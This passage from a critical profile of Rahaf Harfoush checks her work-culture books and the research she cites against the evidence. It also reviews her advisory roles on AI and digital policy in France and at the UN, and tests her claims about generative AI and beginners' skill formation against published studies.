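She offers no method for fixing the problem and warns readers who want one to choose another book. Instead, she asks readers to examine where their beliefs about work came from, with questions such as whether being busy makes them feel valuable. Some readers complained to her that the book had too much history and no solution. Her approach leaves much of the effort to individuals, which is slightly at odds with her view that employers' systems are at fault. She has since said more about employers, and Monthly Barometer's *Ask our experts* (2021) reports her warning against "wellbeing-washing", in which a company offers wellness schemes without dealing with the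 causes of stress.

Independent reviews are scarce. AudioFile's *HUSTLE & FLOAT* (2022), a short review of the audiobook, calls Harfoush a "self-proclaimed productivity scholar" but describes her main idea as sensible and her reading as lively, if sometimes oddly paced. It doesn't assess her evidence. In *NEW BOOK*, on the website Product Hunt, Harfoush quotes *Fortune*'s praise for the book's "host of actionable solutions". That praise is odd, because she says the book has no quick fix.

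### The research she cites

When the host of How to be Awesome at Your Job asked for her favourite piece of research, Harfoush described an experiment in which people sat in a room without their phones, with only a device that gave electric shocks. She said people would rather shock themselves than be bored for 15 minutes, and took this as a sign of "our addiction to information stimulation".

The study is *Just think: The challenges of the disengaged mind*, which the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues published in *Science* in 2014. She describes the set-up correctly, but the result was less dramatic. Of the participants who had earlier said they would pay to avoid another shock, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women gave themselves at least one, so most of the 42 sat through the 15 minutes without pressing the button. The experiment also doesn't show that they missed information in particular,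 since an empty room also lacks company, movement and things to do. It may count against her advice to rest more, because it suggests that many people find doing nothing unpleasant whatever they believe about work.

In the TED talk she cites researchers at the University of Southern California, who found that letting the mind wander helps people develop an identity, make sense of social situations and form moral judgements. These are good reasons to value free time, but none is about having better ideas at work. As proof that people won't stop working even when they can, she says that the average American employee takes only half of their paid leave. Guilt could be one cause, but so could a heavy workload or a disapproving boss.

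Harfoush claims that job satisfaction rose during the 2008 financial crisis, even though people who kept their jobs often had to do the work of colleagues who had lost theirs. She thinks people were so grateful to be employed that they came to associate overwork with security, and that companies never went back to the old workload. When the host asked whether she had data comparing the years before 2008 with the present, she said yes and referred to a chapter in the book, but gave no figures. Average satisfaction could have risen without those who kept their jobs becoming any happier, because the people who lost theirs would have dropped out of the average.

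### From one book to the other

Both books criticize approaches to work that date from the industrial revolution and treat everybody alike. Klick made this criticism of most management tools, and Harfoush makes it of modern ideas about productivity. Both recommend fitting work to the individual. In *The Decoded Company*, the employer collects data on each person to decide what help they need, while in *Hustle and Float*, people learn their own rhythms and arrange their work around them.

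They differ most on time-keeping. In the TED talk, Harfoush criticises the "dreaded time sheet", which puts people under pressure to justify every second of their day. Segal said that Genome had replaced time sheets, but its users could track their tasks to the second and Klick required them to schedule their time. When Goldstein posted a reminder to record billable hours accurately, it drew 44 replies and comments within a day, many explaining why such accuracy was impossible. Klick presents this exchange as a sign of its openness, though it could equally serve as an example in *Hustle and Float*. Klick did work out a solution with the critics within three days.

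Harfoush has explained why she began writing about overwork, but apparently not whether she changed her mind about Genome. In the interview with Wish, *The Decoded Company* comes up only as the book she was promoting when she burned out. She doesn't discuss Genome or say whether close measurement of staff contributes to overwork.

Her later statements suggest a change of emphasis more than a reversal. In Dunod's *Overbookés*, an interview for the French edition of *Hustle and Float*, she says that productivity itself isn't bad, but that present systems were never designed for today's kind of work. Monthly Barometer reports that she doesn't object to measuring performance, provided the measure allows for rest. She also wants companies to test new arrangements and judge them by results. She suggested to Bayes Business School that a company could pilot a shorter week for two months to prove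 the benefits with numbers. This is close to the method of *The Decoded Company*, applied to a working pattern instead of a person.

She cites four-day-week experiments in Iceland and New Zealand, and says wellbeing improved and productivity didn't fall. The Icelandic trials mostly cut the week from 40 hours to 35 or 36, so they are better evidence for slightly shorter hours than for a four-day week.

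Harfoush could reconcile the two books by arguing that employers should measure what people achieve and stop measuring how busy they look. But Genome recorded both, and she has not said which parts of it she would keep.

### The fourth book

Harfoush told Wish that after *Hustle and Float* she began working on "humane productivity", meaning ways for ambitious people to get things done without damaging their health. The biography accompanying the interview, which dates from August 2022 or later, announced a book, *Humane Productivity*, for 2023. The book does not appear to have come out.

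Harfoush does have a LinkedIn Learning video course called *Humane Productivity*, which is 52 minutes long according to a copy of the course page (Harfoush, 2022). The course is more practical than *Hustle and Float*. Its syllabus, as listed on Class Central, includes building a "burnout-proof productivity plan", using a calendar to protect time for rest, and what to do when a boss objects. The course was already available when the biography promised the book, so it was probably a companion to the book and not a replacement.

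The same biography says that she also publishes fiction as Hanna Noble and that her second novel, *The Reckoning*, appeared in August 2022. She told Wish that she would now accept spending nine months on a book she could have finished in six. That may help explain a delay, but the planned date was three years ago.

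## Advising on AI and her views of its effects

Harfoush received her most prominent appointment, to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, in 2023, the year *Humane Productivity* had been due. Secretary-General António Guterres announced the body on 26 October. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists her as "Digital Anthropologist, France", so speaker biographies that date the appointment to 2024 are wrong.

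### The UN advisory body

Governments and the public could nominate candidates, and Guterres made the final choice. Members served in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers or countries, though nearly all were affiliated with an institution. The list includes officials from Spain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, and professors of computer science and law. Harfoush is the only one of the 39 listed by occupation alone, with no employer, office or organisation.

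The UN does not appear to have explained why it chose particular people. A later web page, the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the usual outline of her career but also calls her a fellow of the "Oxford Institute of Digital Culture". This seems to combine the names of the Oxford Internet Institute, where she is a visiting fellow, and her own Red Thread Institute of Digital Culture. The error suggests that the UN published the biography without much checking. The page is good evidence of her UN post, but not of the rest of her career.

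The body published an interim report in December 2023 and the final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The members' main complaint was that few countries had a say. They looked at seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. They recommended:

- an international scientific panel to assess what AI can do and what risks it carries
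- a regular policy dialogue on AI governance at the UN
- an exchange to keep track of technical standards for AI
- a network of centres offering training, computing power and data
- a global fund for countries that cannot afford these things
- a global framework for handling the data that AI systems learn from
- a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat

They did not propose a world AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but they thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

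Governments backed the first two proposals in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted days after the report came out. The UN General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025. The scientific panel has 40 members, who took up their posts in 2026. It summarises research and cannot make rules. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Harfoush does not appear to have a seat on the panel or a formal part in the dialogue.

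The report was issued by the body as a whole and does not attribute arguments to individual members. Harfoush can claim some credit for a document that led to two new UN institutions, which is more than most expert groups achieve, but an outsider can't tell how much she contributed. Her public remarks from the time do little to clarify this. Ivey's *Leaders must consider the ethical, social, and cultural implications of technology* (2023) reports that she gave a keynote by video from France because of her UN commitments. It quotes her at length on AI in business and culture, but not on what the UN should do.

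### The National Digital Council

Harfoush had already been advising the French government for more than two years. In a press kit dated 11 February 2021, the Conseil national du numérique (2021) listed her among the 21 people on the renewed National Digital Council. The others included four members of parliament, the philosopher Anne Alombert and Justine Cassell, who studies how people interact with machines. Harfoush said she was particularly interested in the ethics of AI, the digital revival of rural areas and French cybersecurity. Her interest in AI therefore predates the boom that followed ChatGPT's release almost two years later. Her entry spells the surname "Harfouch", so she is easy to miss in French records.

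During her time there, the Conseil national du numérique produced *Civilisation numérique*, a short book that lists her as a member. The book is undated but is probably from early 2022, because it mentions events of late 2021 and European laws that were still under negotiation.

The book begins with early internet users' hope that free information would strengthen democracy. The council thinks many people lost that hope in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. More privacy scandals followed, and a handful of companies grew more powerful. The council partly blames the internet's libertarian culture, in which regulation was seen as alien, so those with the most economic power could take control. The council discusses AI only briefly in these opening chapters, mentioning advertising systems that capture people's attention and the EU's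 draft AI Act, which proposed to ban social scoring and systems that manipulate people subliminally. The book presents the council's shared thinking, so it is weak evidence of Harfoush's own views.

The council no longer exists in that form. A decree of 4 September 2025 changed its rules, and the government appointed new members four days later, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council*. The Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Synthèse de la consultation* describes the new body as the successor to the council set up in 2011. The directory of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique lists 17 people, and Harfoush is not among them. Senator Patrick Chaize is the only one who also sat on the 2021 council.

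Her departure date is less clear. Members served two-year terms, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2021), the record of a hearing with the council's co-chairs. Her first term would therefore have ended in early 2023. Her SXSW biography still described her as a member in 2025, so the government may have renewed her term, unless the biography was out of date. She had left by September 2025.

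### Macron's commission and the Cambridge affiliation

According to SXSW and an event biography written after her UN appointment, President Emmanuel Macron named Harfoush to a "Commission on AI's Impact on Democracy". This is almost certainly "Les Lumières à l'ère numérique" ("The Enlightenment in the digital age"), the commission Macron launched on 29 September 2021 under the sociologist Gérald Bronner. The commission's *Les Lumières à l'ère numérique* (2022) lists Harfoush as one of its 14 members.

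Its subject was false information online. In his letter to Bronner, Macron pointed to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and to the anti-vaccine movement in France. He asked the commission to:

- survey what researchers knew about the internet's effects on citizens
- propose measures in education, prevention, regulation and the prosecution of people who spread hatred
- suggest new shared spaces for democratic life online
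- analyse the threats that France faced through the internet

The letter mentions algorithms but not AI. When Bronner later appeared before a parliamentary committee, its chair, Isabelle Rauch, described the remit in similar terms, referring to the growing digitisation of society and its effects on how people receive information (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 10*).

The commission finished in January 2022, about four months after it began. It found that false information makes up a minority of what circulates online and that people can usually tell it from reliable information. Some still misleads them, partly because social networks mix news with so much entertainment that users are not wary. Algorithms add to the problem by ranking posts by how well they hold attention. They also distort users' sense of how common a view is and can give small extreme groups too much influence. The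 members recommended better interfaces, more responsibility for influencers, access to platforms' data for researchers and more teaching of critical thinking. They admitted that research on how common disinformation is and how it affects people was still limited.

Harfoush therefore did sit on a presidential commission, and her UN biography correctly describes its subject as technology and democracy. Descriptions that call it an AI commission replace that subject with a more fashionable one. The change is small, but it resembles the small changes of wording she blamed for the row over her role in the Obama campaign.

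The Cambridge affiliation has less support, as it so far rests only on speaker biographies. The same event biography lists her as a research affiliate of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, and AAE Speakers repeated the affiliation in 2026. An April 2024 copy of the centre's team page lists its staff, its board and about thirty affiliates, but not Harfoush. She may have joined later.

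### Tools and their makers' beliefs

The fullest accounts of Harfoush's views on AI describe the 2023 keynote for her old business school and a talk at the Festival of Speech, an event held by the speaker agency JLA. JLA's write-up is undated. Neither account is independent, since JLA also takes bookings for her, and neither reports any objections from the audience.

In both talks she argued that every tool reflects somebody's idea of what the world should be like. At the Ivey event she showed AI-generated pictures of chief executives. Most were men in suits and glasses, although the prompts hadn't asked for any of these details. She wants leaders to find out what assumptions are built into a tool and whether they fit their organisation's values.

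This conflates designers' choices with patterns that a model learns from its data. Designers do choose some of what a tool rewards, as the Obama campaign's staff did when they decided how many points a phone call was worth. But a model can draw chief executives as men in glasses even if nobody at the company that built it believes they should look that way. The model learns from existing pictures, in which most chief executives are men, and it may exaggerate the pattern. In *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, Nicoletti and Bass (2023) of Bloomberg examined thousands of images made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. About 3% of the judges it drew were women, compared with 34% of judges in the United States.

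Harfoush is right that a tool can carry a bias its users never asked for. But asking about the maker's beliefs won't reveal a bias the maker doesn't know about. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants, another of her examples, would learn more by giving the system matched applications from men and women and comparing the results.

She also advises leaders to spend time on TikTok, because digital spaces reveal "profound shifts in societal values". One of her examples of how technology shapes beliefs is Joan MacDonald, a Canadian in her seventies who documented her fitness training online and now encourages others to defy stereotypes about age. Leaders may well notice things on TikTok that they would otherwise miss, but it chooses videos according to what each user watches, so a manager's feed is a poor sample of society. The Bronner Commission, of which Harfoush was a member, had warned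 that social networks distort how representative and popular a view seems.

Harfoush thinks AI will help and harm people at the same time, and that arguing for or against it misses the point. JLA reports examples of the benefits, such as better cancer diagnosis and the prediction of natural disasters. The harmful side includes AI's entry into love and grief, through chatbot partners and imitations of the dead. In the 2023 talk she discussed Amazon's announcement that its Alexa assistant might copy the voices of dead relatives, and warned that fraudsters were already exploiting this kind of intimacy. The examples are sound, but almost any important technology both helps and harms. The harder question is which uses to allow, and on that she mostly tells leaders to be thoughtful, transparent and curious.

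She does not appear to have taken a public position on extinction risk, loss of control, specific AI laws or a pause in development.

### Experts and beginners

At the Festival of Speech, Harfoush said that society was moving from a "searching culture" to a "generating culture". People who search have to find and compare sources, whereas people who ask an AI system get a single finished answer and may accept it. There is some evidence that people check less. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of question that produce a summary, and the figures don't measure whether anybody's judgement got worse, which is the harm Harfoush predicts.

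She thinks the danger is greatest for beginners. Experienced staff can use AI to get through routine work because they know enough to spot its mistakes. Students and new employees lack that knowledge and may never acquire it if AI does their work. At the Ivey event, she gave the example of a law firm that made new recruits write 50 contracts by hand before they could use AI.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI at work, seems to contradict her. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled improved by about a third, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did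 as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

But these figures measure the agent and the assistant together. If the assistant supplies what a beginner lacks, the beginner's output rises whether or not they learn anything. To measure learning, researchers have to see how agents perform once the assistant is removed.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and students who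 had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among adults. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task with an unfamiliar software library and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. People who asked the assistant for explanations generally learned more than those who had it write the code.

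These two experiments support Harfoush's warning about using AI to skip the work of learning. They also suggest that she draws the line between experts and beginners in the wrong place. Although the programmers already knew the programming language, they learned less about the new library when they had AI. An experienced lawyer moving into a new field could have the same problem. How people use the tool also matters, so a ban like the law firm's is not the only answer. In Turkey, a tutor that withheld answers avoided the harm, though it didn't improve exam results. The write-up omits the law firm's name and whether its recruits became better lawyers.

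The support study also has some evidence against her view. During outages of the assistant, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it. This may be because the assistant's suggestions reflected what the company's best agents did, similar problems came up repeatedly, and the agents had to decide each time whether to use the suggestion. They got much more practice than a student who copies the answer to an equation.

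Those data are from 2020 and 2021, and the assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family. Current models can do whole tasks that once gave beginners their practice, so people may learn less from working beside them than the support agents did. Better models could also make some old skills less useful. Writing 50 contracts by hand is good training for finding an AI system's mistakes, but that skill is useful only while a trained lawyer can find mistakes that another AI system would miss. Neither write-up reports Harfoush discussing what people should learn once lawyers can no longer do that.
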